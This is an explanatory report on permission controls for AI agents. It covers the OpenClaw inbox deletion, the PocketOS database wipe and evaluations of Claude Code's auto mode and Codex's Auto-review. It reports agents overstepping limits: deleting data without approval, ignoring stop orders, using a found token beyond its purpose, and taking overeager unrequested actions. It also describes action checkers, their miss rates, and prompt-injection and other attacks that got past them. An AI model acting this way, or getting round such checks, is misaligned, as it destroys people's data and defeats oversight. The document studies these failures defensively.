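With a predictor, users answer fewer questions, but permissions depend on a model's judgment. As with Chrome's gating function, ordinary software would enforce the predictor's wrong decisions as well as its right ones. Wu and colleagues propose running the predictor in the software that surrounds the agent's language model and giving that model no direct access to the predictor. They assume that some tools may be malicious, but their accuracy figures don't measure how accurate the predictor is when a malicious tool disguises its requests as routine.

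The predictor is also designed to match the user's choices, not to grant the least access a task needs. If it learns from someone who shares too much, it will probably share too much. Past approvals may also not show what the person wanted. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about coding agents. They advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may approve requests out of fatigue.

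Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, try to make predictions easier to check. Their system, ARIEL, reuses an earlier decision only if it logically settles the new one. For example, if a user agreed to share their full Social Security number with a bank to open an account, ARIEL can approve sharing part of the number with the same bank for the same purpose. If no earlier decision settles the new one, ARIEL asks the user. When judging which requests users would approve, ARIEL reduced errors by up to 40.6% compared with giving a language model the past decisions, as measured by the F1 score, which combines wrong approvals and missed ones. A language model still ranks how sensitive different data is, so an error in the ranking can produce a bad permission. The design also assumes that nobody is trying to manipulate the requests.

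Users also need a way to correct a predictor. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, including the predictor from Wu and colleagues' study, which Roesner co-wrote. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Wu and colleagues say a complete system would need this, and suggest not using automatic prediction for the types of data that people disagree about most. In the dating example, the system would then probably have asked the user, because employment details were among the types that divided participants most.

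## An emptied inbox and a deleted database: harm without an attacker

An agent can destroy data even when no one has deceived it. In February 2026 an assistant deleted more than 200 of a Meta researcher's emails, and in April a coding agent deleted a small software company's main database. Nobody has reported hostile content in either case.

### The inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through chat messages. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had used it for weeks on a small test inbox before trying it on her real one. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails without her approval.

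Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshot. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept running commands to clear old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone and, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), said she had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". There she ended the agent's processes.

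The evidence is Yue's own posts and screenshots. TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened, according to its article in Powered by AI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026).

### How a summary can lose an instruction

Yue blamed context compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every email the agent opens uses some of it. When the window is nearly full, the software has a model summarise the older conversation, and the agent continues from the summary.

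If each email took 500 tokens and the context window held 200,000, a test inbox of 200 emails would need 100,000 tokens and fit. A real inbox of 5,000 emails would need 2.5 million, so the software would have to compact the conversation repeatedly. Weeks of success on the test inbox would then be weak evidence about the real one, because compaction can lose the instruction and may never have run during testing.

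In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on Yue's case. They asked an agent using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest deletions but not carry them out until told to. After compaction, a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion.

| | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
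| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the user repeating the rule | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 2 of those 25, compared with 28 of the 75 where the summary lost the rule. These rates are rough because the sessions came from only 20 random starting points, each with five wordings of the message to continue.

Wang and colleagues explain that summaries are written mainly to keep the task going, so they record the goal, the progress and the next step. In one session, the summary dropped a rule like Yue's and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, so an agent could follow the summary exactly and still break the rule.

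Stronger models also lose rules during compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming tasks. In one set of tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth left out about two. In records of real users' sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule may exist only in the conversation.

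Yue's explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. She told another user that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She thought she might have missed one but hadn't worked out whether she had.

Better compaction would help. Wang and colleagues built a tool that extracts a user's rules and adds them to the summary separately. It kept over 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary methods. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Compaction*, the software now carries a copy of the user's active request through repeated summaries. That would probably have preserved Yue's rule, because the rule was in the same message as the request. A rule from an earlier message could still disappear, and OpenClaw warns on the same page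 that older details may leave the model's context.

### Instructions and enforced permissions

Yue's rule was an instruction, text that influences what the model does next. That text can go missing, or the model can fail to follow it. Neither failure affects a permission enforced outside the model. With a read-only token, Yue's agent couldn't have deleted anything, whatever the summary left out.

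After the accident, the agent saved the rule in its memory file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that such a file effectively survives compaction. The rule is now harder to lose, but it is still an instruction that the model can fail to follow.

OpenClaw also had a control that could enforce the rule. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes how software on the computer checks each command against a policy and a list of allowed commands, and can require the user's approval. However, in a May 2026 version of the document, the default was to run commands without approval. Yue's settings aren't public. A user who types "confirm before acting" into the chat could easily believe they have turned on such a control.

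### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the April accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says the company was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found that two credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

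The agent looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it also allowed almost any other action on the account. The volume held the production database, with the live data customers depended on, and its backups. One request deleted both, which Crane says took nine seconds.

The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

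Unlike Yue's rule, the relevant instructions don't seem to have been lost. Crane says that both Cursor's standard instructions and PocketOS's own rules warned against destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted one of these rules and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such a reply is text generated from patterns and the conversation, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

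Railway's published response is better evidence, because it confirms the main facts from the other party's position. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* says the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway recovered the database, apparently in full, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* says this took two days. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the accident.

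### Which protections would have worked

The two accidents call for partly different protections:

| Protection | Yue's inbox | PocketOS's database |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | No help | No help |
| Read-only or draft-only access | Prevents the deletions and still allows suggestions | Prevents the deletion only if no other token is within reach, and blocks repairs |
| Narrower token | Prevents the deletions if it excludes deleting | Prevents the deletion if it covers only domains |
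| Delayed or reversible deletion | Makes the loss recoverable | Makes the loss recoverable |
| Separate backups | Allow a restore | Allow a restore, except for the newest data |
| Approval enforced in software | Works if Yue reads the request | Works if the agent can't approve its own request |
| Stop control outside the conversation | Saves the emails not yet deleted | Too slow |

Neither incident involved planted instructions, so a filter that looks for them would have found nothing. A checker that reviews the agent's actions might have flagged the deletions. Anthropic built such a checker partly because its own coding agent had sometimes overreached in similar ways.

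Read-only access suited the first stage of Yue's task well. The agent could have listed the emails it would delete, and Yue could then have deleted them herself or granted a short-lived permission covering only those messages. With draft-only access, the agent could have labelled them for her to review. At PocketOS, the agent had to make changes in staging, so with read-only access it could have described the fault but not repaired it.

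Restricting the token assigned to an agent also does little if the agent can find another. PocketOS needed to either keep the agent from reading the domain token, for example with a sandbox that hid unrelated files, or make sure the token couldn't delete a database.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a suitable token existed. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that a token can cover the whole account, one workspace, one project or one environment, but that this choice wasn't obvious on the token page. A staging-only token would have protected the production database. But these levels don't limit which operations a token can perform, so a token for managing domains in production might still have been able to delete the production volume. Railway's narrower permissions for outside apps might have solved this,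 though Abdelwahab describes them as meant for a different use.

Delayed deletion would have worked without anyone having to predict the mistake. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the agent used the API, the interface for other software, which deleted them at once. Railway has since added the same delay there. Crane contacted the company within ten minutes, so even a one-hour delay would have been enough. The drawback is that data people have good reason to erase also remains for two days. In Yue's case, one command referred to moving mail to the trash. If the emails went there, she could probably have restored them until the mail service emptied it.

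Backups help only if the same action can't delete them. According to Railway's documentation, as quoted by Crane, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway says it also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. It now delays deleting backups as well. Separate copies don't interfere with an agent's work, but restoring them takes time, and anything that changed since the last copy is lost.

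An approval step would have given both owners a chance to refuse. Crane wants one that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Asking for the volume's name wouldn't be enough, because an agent can type that too. But mandatory approval would interrupt automated programs that legitimately delete old test volumes overnight. OpenClaw's command controls have a similar problem. If a user allows the mail program by name, the agent can use it to search and to delete without asking. To allow only searches, the user has to restrict the program's arguments.

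OpenClaw had a stop command when Yue needed one. PC Gamer (2026) reports that the single word "stop" would apparently have ended the task, but Yue never sent it alone. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) for the following day's test version list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new stop phrases, which match two of her messages, but not the third, "Stop don't do anything". A stop button would be more dependable, because a frightened user wouldn't have to find the right words. Yue had at least three minutes to press one, whereas the damage at PocketOS was complete in nine seconds.

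### How often agents overreach

Two accidents can show how a safeguard fails but not how often. *Designing Safe Agent Permissions* (Ugochukwu, 2026) cites a count by the security company Cyera, which reviewed 7,246 public reports of AI incidents and verified 344 as relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an autonomous system caused harm in live use with no attacker involved. The count doesn't include the number of agents in use or the tasks they completed safely, so it doesn't give an accident rate either. Dramatic failures are also more likely to become public than small ones.

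*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduced the first benchmark devoted to overeager behaviour. In *SNARE* (2026), agents took unauthorised actions in 19.5% of harmless coding tasks. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out such actions, so the figure is not an estimate of how often everyday tasks go wrong.

Instructions can still make a large difference. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but did so in 17.1% of runs when the prompt left this out. This is a good reason to state the limits of a task, although a later summary could omit them.

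Enforced permissions still allow some mistakes. Suppose Yue had reviewed a list of 200 emails and approved their deletion, but missed a tax receipt among the newsletters. The agent would have had the right token and her approval, so it would have deleted the receipt. She could then recover it only from the trash or a backup, and only if she noticed in time.

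## Claude Code: human approval compared with an automated check

An approval prompt would have helped Yue or Crane only if they had read it. The most detailed evidence on whether people read these prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to ask the user before nearly every change. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, an action checker makes most of those decisions instead.

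Auto mode became the default on several plans on 14 August, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. To justify the change, the company published comparisons between the automated checker and human reviewers. Outside researchers have reported less favorable results for the checker.

### The choices in Claude Code

| Setting | What the agent can do without asking | What limits the damage |
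|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | Read files and run some harmless commands | The user's answer to each approval prompt |
| Allow rules | Run commands that match patterns the user has chosen | How narrow the patterns are |
| Sandbox | Run most commands inside a boundary | Limits on files and network access, enforced by the operating system |
| Auto mode | Anything that fixed rules or the checker allow | The rules and the checker's judgment |
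| Bypass mode | Almost everything | Any rules that forbid specific actions |

A developer can combine some of these, for example by running auto mode inside a sandbox. Rules that forbid an action apply in every mode.

Many developers had stopped answering prompts before the default changed. According to Anthropic's August announcement, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which permits almost as much. It is unclear from the announcement whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

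Amazon has similar figures for its coding agent, Kiro. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that over one week, users approved 97.1% of prompts and started 13.4% of sessions with the prompts turned off.

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts without relying on a model's judgment. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports 84% fewer prompts after the company added a sandbox to Claude Code, because the agent could work freely inside the boundary. Anthropic warns that the built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not everything else that runs in a session.

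Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented auto mode in March as a middle path between constant approval prompts and no checks. Auto mode was then a research preview, and Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

Suppose a developer types "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and copies may exist both on the developer's computer and on a server that colleagues share. The agent lists the branches on the server and proposes a command to delete every one whose name fits a pattern. Auto mode deals with the command in this order:

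1. Ordinary software applies the user's own rules, which can block an action, allow it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any allow rule so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. Software lets most read-only actions and edits to files inside the project go ahead, with exceptions for certain protected files.
3. Almost everything else goes to the checker. In its first stage, the checker gives a single yes or no without any reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
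4. If the first stage objects, the checker examines the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
5. If the second stage also objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The checker should block the branch deletion. The request was vague, the command is hard to undo, and the developer may have meant only their local branches. Anthropic took this example from its log of real incidents. Under its instructions, the checker treats whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it doesn't count a question such as "can we fix this?" as permission to act.

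Consent also has to be specific. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user has to name the branch to lift a block on a "force-push" (overwriting the shared history of a branch). Telling Claude that it may force-push isn't enough, and the approval normally covers one action.

An automated check can catch an agent that tries to grant more access than the user requested. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. The checker blocked the assignment because it went beyond the request. A permission system could also have prevented this, but only if someone had ruled out that role in advance.

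Auto mode also has a content filter that scans web pages, files and other tool results for planted instructions, and adds a warning before the agent reads anything suspicious. The filter and the checker examine different things, so an attack has to get past the filter, get the agent to follow its instructions, and produce an action that the checker classifies as safe and in line with the user's request.

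### What the checker doesn't receive

The checker reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, and the project's standing instructions. Software removes the agent's own prose and the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it can't persuade the checker to approve an action. An agent trying to delete a database might write that the database is "definitely" a test copy, and a checker that reads this may accept the claim. An attacker's text usually enters the conversation through tool results, so removing them keeps that text away from the checker. Chrome's User Alignment Critic works on much the same principle.

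The checker often doesn't need the prose and tool results that are withheld from it. If a web page tricks the agent into sending passwords to an unknown address, the outgoing request looks wrong regardless of what was on the page. When Anthropic tried including the prose and tool results, the checker became worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the lowest miss rate, but the checker then blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because it could no longer see their requests.

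The drawback is that the checker can't determine where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes cancelling job abc123, the agent may have looked the number up properly, chosen the closest match, or made it up, and the tool call would be the same in each case. Anthropic has since filled in some gaps by having software collect facts directly. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work, software now tests whether there is any and gives the checker the result.

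The checker can misjudge what the user wants. It reads limits such as "don't push until I've reviewed this" from the conversation each time, so context compaction can remove them, as it may have removed Yue's instruction. For users who need a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that forbids the action. If someone persuades the user to paste in a harmful request, the request looks to the checker like the user's consent, much as it did to Copilot in Reprompt.

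### The March tests

Anthropic first tested the checker on three sets of actions: ordinary actions from its employees' everyday use of Claude Code, real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and synthetic exfiltration attempts, many of them disguised.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Exfiltration attempts missed (of 1,000) |
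|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only the actions the first stage flagged. It can release those actions but can't block any others, so it lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate.

Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 ordinary actions and 100 overeager ones. The first stage alone would stop 850 ordinary actions and miss about 7 overeager ones. Auto mode uses both stages, which would reduce these false alarms to 40 but increase the misses to 17. A developer would probably abandon a checker that interfered with one action in 12, so the first stage alone isn't a realistic alternative. But a false alarm usually leads to only one retry, so Anthropic might have been able to tolerate more of them in exchange for fewer misses.

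The 17% miss rate is the figure most relevant to accidents like the one at PocketOS, but it is also the least certain. It comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly accepted something the user had said as consent. For example, it treated a user's request that Claude "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the checker's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

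Whether 17% is good enough depends on what the user did before auto mode. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned the checks off, and "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved each action. In August, Anthropic published a study of how often people catch a dangerous command.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

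The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. The overlap between them looks like this:

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that required both the checker and the person to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the checker alone. If their errors were independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the checker missed. They caught six, so the commands that got past the checker seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Adding a tired reviewer to an automated check may therefore stop fewer commands than multiplying the two miss rates suggests.

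People also showed approval fatigue, refusing fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed level.

The setting probably lowered the testers' scores. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had no customer records to lose and perhaps a good reason to finish quickly. A developer who sees a command aimed at their company's live database may well check it more carefully. Each session also contained one dangerous command, and the published study doesn't include how many harmless commands people or the checker refused. A checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The March false-alarm rate suggests that auto mode doesn't block everything, but that figure comes from an earlier version and different work.

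The gap is hard to explain by differences in attentiveness alone. Even if developers were four times as attentive in their own projects as the testers were, they would refuse only a little over half of such commands.

### Reviewing a plan and reviewing a command

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in March. These high rates don't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one prompt in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The planted commands are much better evidence, because the right answer was always to refuse.

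Users behave quite differently when Claude shows them a plan, rejecting it 39% of the time. In plan mode, the agent reads the code and writes a proposal, and Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user accepts it. Users can ask for changes, or accept the plan and either approve each edit themselves or switch to auto mode.

Some of those rejections must have nothing to do with safety. A developer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or solves the wrong problem, so comparing the 39% with the 3% doesn't measure how many dangers people catch. The 39% does show that people read plans and form opinions about them. Users see a plan once, in ordinary language, before the work starts, and they are well placed to judge whether it is what they wanted. A command can be harder to judge because it may be a line of code whose effects depend on files the user has never opened.

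But a plan can't list every command. At PocketOS, the plan might have been to fix the mismatched credentials in staging. Crane could reasonably have approved it, and the agent could still have searched for a token and deleted the volume, because it chose to do that after running into a problem. Plan review is good for catching a misunderstanding of the task, but the steps an agent improvises need a separate check.

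### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the account holders had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how explicitly the user had asked for the action and on the severity of any harm, from 0 (fully reversible) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company).

Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an unrequested action with a severity of at least 7, roughly the level of deleting records from a live database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. The difference held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

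These are shares of flagged sessions, which are far from typical. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, then out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, about six manual sessions and about seven auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, reversing the ranking. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so outsiders can't rule this out.

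Users also chose their mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on more fragile systems, where a mistake does more damage. Self-selection also affects Anthropic's estimate that auto mode users in teams and companies complete about 25% more pull requests, since the most productive developers may have switched first. Unlike in the experiment, the projects and damage in the session data were real. The data therefore make it less likely that auto mode causes a great deal of harm that the experiment failed to detect.

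### Attacks on the checker

Anthropic also had two outside companies attack auto mode. During a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on further attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

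On those unseen attacks, the new checker caught about half of what the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, seen and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks suggests a real improvement, and is more informative than the combined result because Anthropic could have fitted the new checker to the attacks it already knew. Neither miss rate applies to everyday use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

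The second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with their checkers on and with their checks off.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Checks off | Automated review on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, so the result is due almost entirely to the models' own resistance, and the test could hardly have shown what the checker adds. The measured effect was much larger for Codex, but turning off its checks also removes its sandbox, so part of the improvement may come from the sandbox.

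Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't in the comparison, so every model compared faced attacks tuned on a different model. Using the same attacks on every product makes the comparison fair, but a determined attacker would tune the attack on the product in use, which can make a large difference. Anthropic reports that on another test, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt.

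The test repeated 72 attacks ten times each, so the result is evidence about only 72 different attacks. The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He was more doubtful about its protection against prompt injection and wanted independent confirmation. For example, he doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack hidden in a software package that the agent seemed to have good reason to install.

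### Codex: a boundary first, then a reviewer

Codex's equivalent of auto mode, called Auto-review, places the check differently, at the boundary of a sandbox. Inside the sandbox, Codex can edit the project and run commands but normally can't use the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, actions within the sandbox's limits go ahead without review. When the agent needs to go beyond those limits, a separate agent decides whether to let it. This reviewer replaces the person who would otherwise answer such requests, but doesn't change the sandbox's limits.

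Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox.
- 720 needed to leave it, and each of these would have interrupted the user in manual mode.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused 7.
- After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. In the other three cases, it stopped and asked the user.

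The user is interrupted three times instead of 720. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that employees had approved in real work. It refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, and 99.3% of synthetic injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The refusal rate for injections falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses weren't serious.

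OpenAI measured these rates on synthetic cases. They look better than the 83% of overeager actions that Anthropic's auto mode caught in March, but that figure comes from a small number of real cases, so the two aren't directly comparable. Claude Code did better in the one test that ran both products through the same scenarios.

The design has a clear advantage over a checker with no sandbox, because if the reviewer wrongly allows one action, the sandbox still limits everything else the agent does. But the reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so an agent could delete a week of unsaved work in the project folder without review. OpenAI's testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to give deterministic guarantees.

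### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first outside evaluation of auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up old files without saying which ones. The agent took 253 actions that changed something while working on these requests, and the researchers compared auto mode's decisions with the correct ones.

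Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorized. One reason was that 36.8% of all actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without sending them to the checker. When the usual command for deleting something wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing the file that recorded it. On clean-up tasks, the miss rate reached 92.9%.

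Even among the 160 actions it examined, the checker missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose ambiguous tasks on purpose. That is fair, and Anthropic has changed the checker several times since. Still, their tests focus on the weakness Anthropic itself had found, judging how much a vague request authorizes, and real users often make vague requests.

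In October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a different limit, which is that the text of a command may not reveal what it will do. A developer might ask the agent to remove temporary files and rebuild a program, and the agent might propose the standard command. That command could delete only temporary files in one project, but delete the source code and its history in another whose build file contains different instructions. A checker that reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

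The researchers ran auto mode on 682 coding tasks with a hidden danger and on 102 tasks in which a seemingly harmless tool secretly destroyed a file. They also tested their own system, Caper, which first runs each command in a sandbox, records what it changes, and gives a model a short report of the changes. If the model flags a problem, Caper restores the earlier state.

| Share of tasks that ended in harm | No approval | Auto mode | Caper |
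|---|---|---|---|
| 682 tasks with a hidden danger | 19.7% | 14.8% | 6.7% |
| 102 tasks with a destructive tool | 71.6% | 62.7% | 7.8% |

Auto mode helped only a little in either test. Caper did much better, and it blocked just 1.0% of a matching set of tasks with harmless tools. When the researchers replaced Claude Code's built-in checker with Caper, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. This shows that observing the effects accounted for most of the improvement on the destructive tools.

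Wu and colleagues tested auto mode using GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model, as the agent and a small OpenAI model as the checker. Neither was Anthropic's, so the figures don't establish how well its product works in normal use. Each task was run only once, and the agent without approval ran in different software from auto mode. Wu and colleagues were also comparing their own system with its rivals. These limitations don't affect the basic point about hidden effects, since a better model would receive the same command text.

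Caper can undo changes in the sandbox but can't recall an email or a payment, so it cuts off the network during the trial run. A harmful program could still behave harmlessly during the trial and do damage later, and the researchers didn't test attacks designed to do this.

The strongest evidence against the Trajectory Labs result came within weeks. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got harmful code to run under auto mode in most attempts, and that in a few runs the checker blocked Claude's effort to stop the code. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger made only five attempts with each version, and that his attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios. Both results can therefore be correct, which is a good reason not to read "0 of 720" as an attack rate of zero. Rehberger and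 Willison both concluded that an agent at risk of attack should run in a sandbox with a restricted network and no access to the user's credentials.

### What is left for people to review

Together, the studies make a strong case against asking people to approve commands one at a time. Anthropic's experiment, the falling refusal rate within sessions and the number of users who turn prompts off all support this conclusion, and Amazon's data also show users turning prompts off. Approving commands this way leaves people responsible for each decision but with very little influence over it.

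These studies don't show that human review is useless in general, because none of them compared auto mode with a careful reviewer who received a few important requests and had time to examine them. Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough, since the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Each request probably also has to explain the consequences clearly enough for the person to judge them. For example, "Delete the live database and all its backups" is easier to refuse than the line of code that does it.

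The studies also favour automated checks that judge an agent's actions over those that judge the wording of the emails it reads. Copilot's filters had to decide from an email's wording whether it was hostile, and researchers kept finding wording that passed. An action checker often has an easier decision, because sending a password to a stranger is wrong whatever the email says. The results are least encouraging where the action itself is ambiguous, either because the user was vague or because the command's effects are hidden.

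Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They watch the agent's general direction and step in when it goes wrong. This kind of supervision takes expertise and attention, and would have been far too slow to help at PocketOS.

Some products send only the doubtful cases to a person. Amazon's version of auto mode approves actions it classifies as safe, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers the rest to the user. Giri and Raina report that it referred about 2% of the actions it reviewed during a week of use inside the company. This works only if the model can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, and Anthropic's account of its own misses suggests that a checker can be wrongly confident that the user has agreed.

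The alternative is to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and Claude Code lets them enforce this with an "ask" rule, which forces a prompt even in auto mode. A company could let the agent run tests freely, leave unfamiliar commands to the checker, and require a person's approval for every release to customers. The developer might then face two prompts a week instead of hundreds a day. But the rule matches a command as written, so an agent that gets the same result with a different command may not trigger it. Withholding the production credentials from the agent would close that gap.
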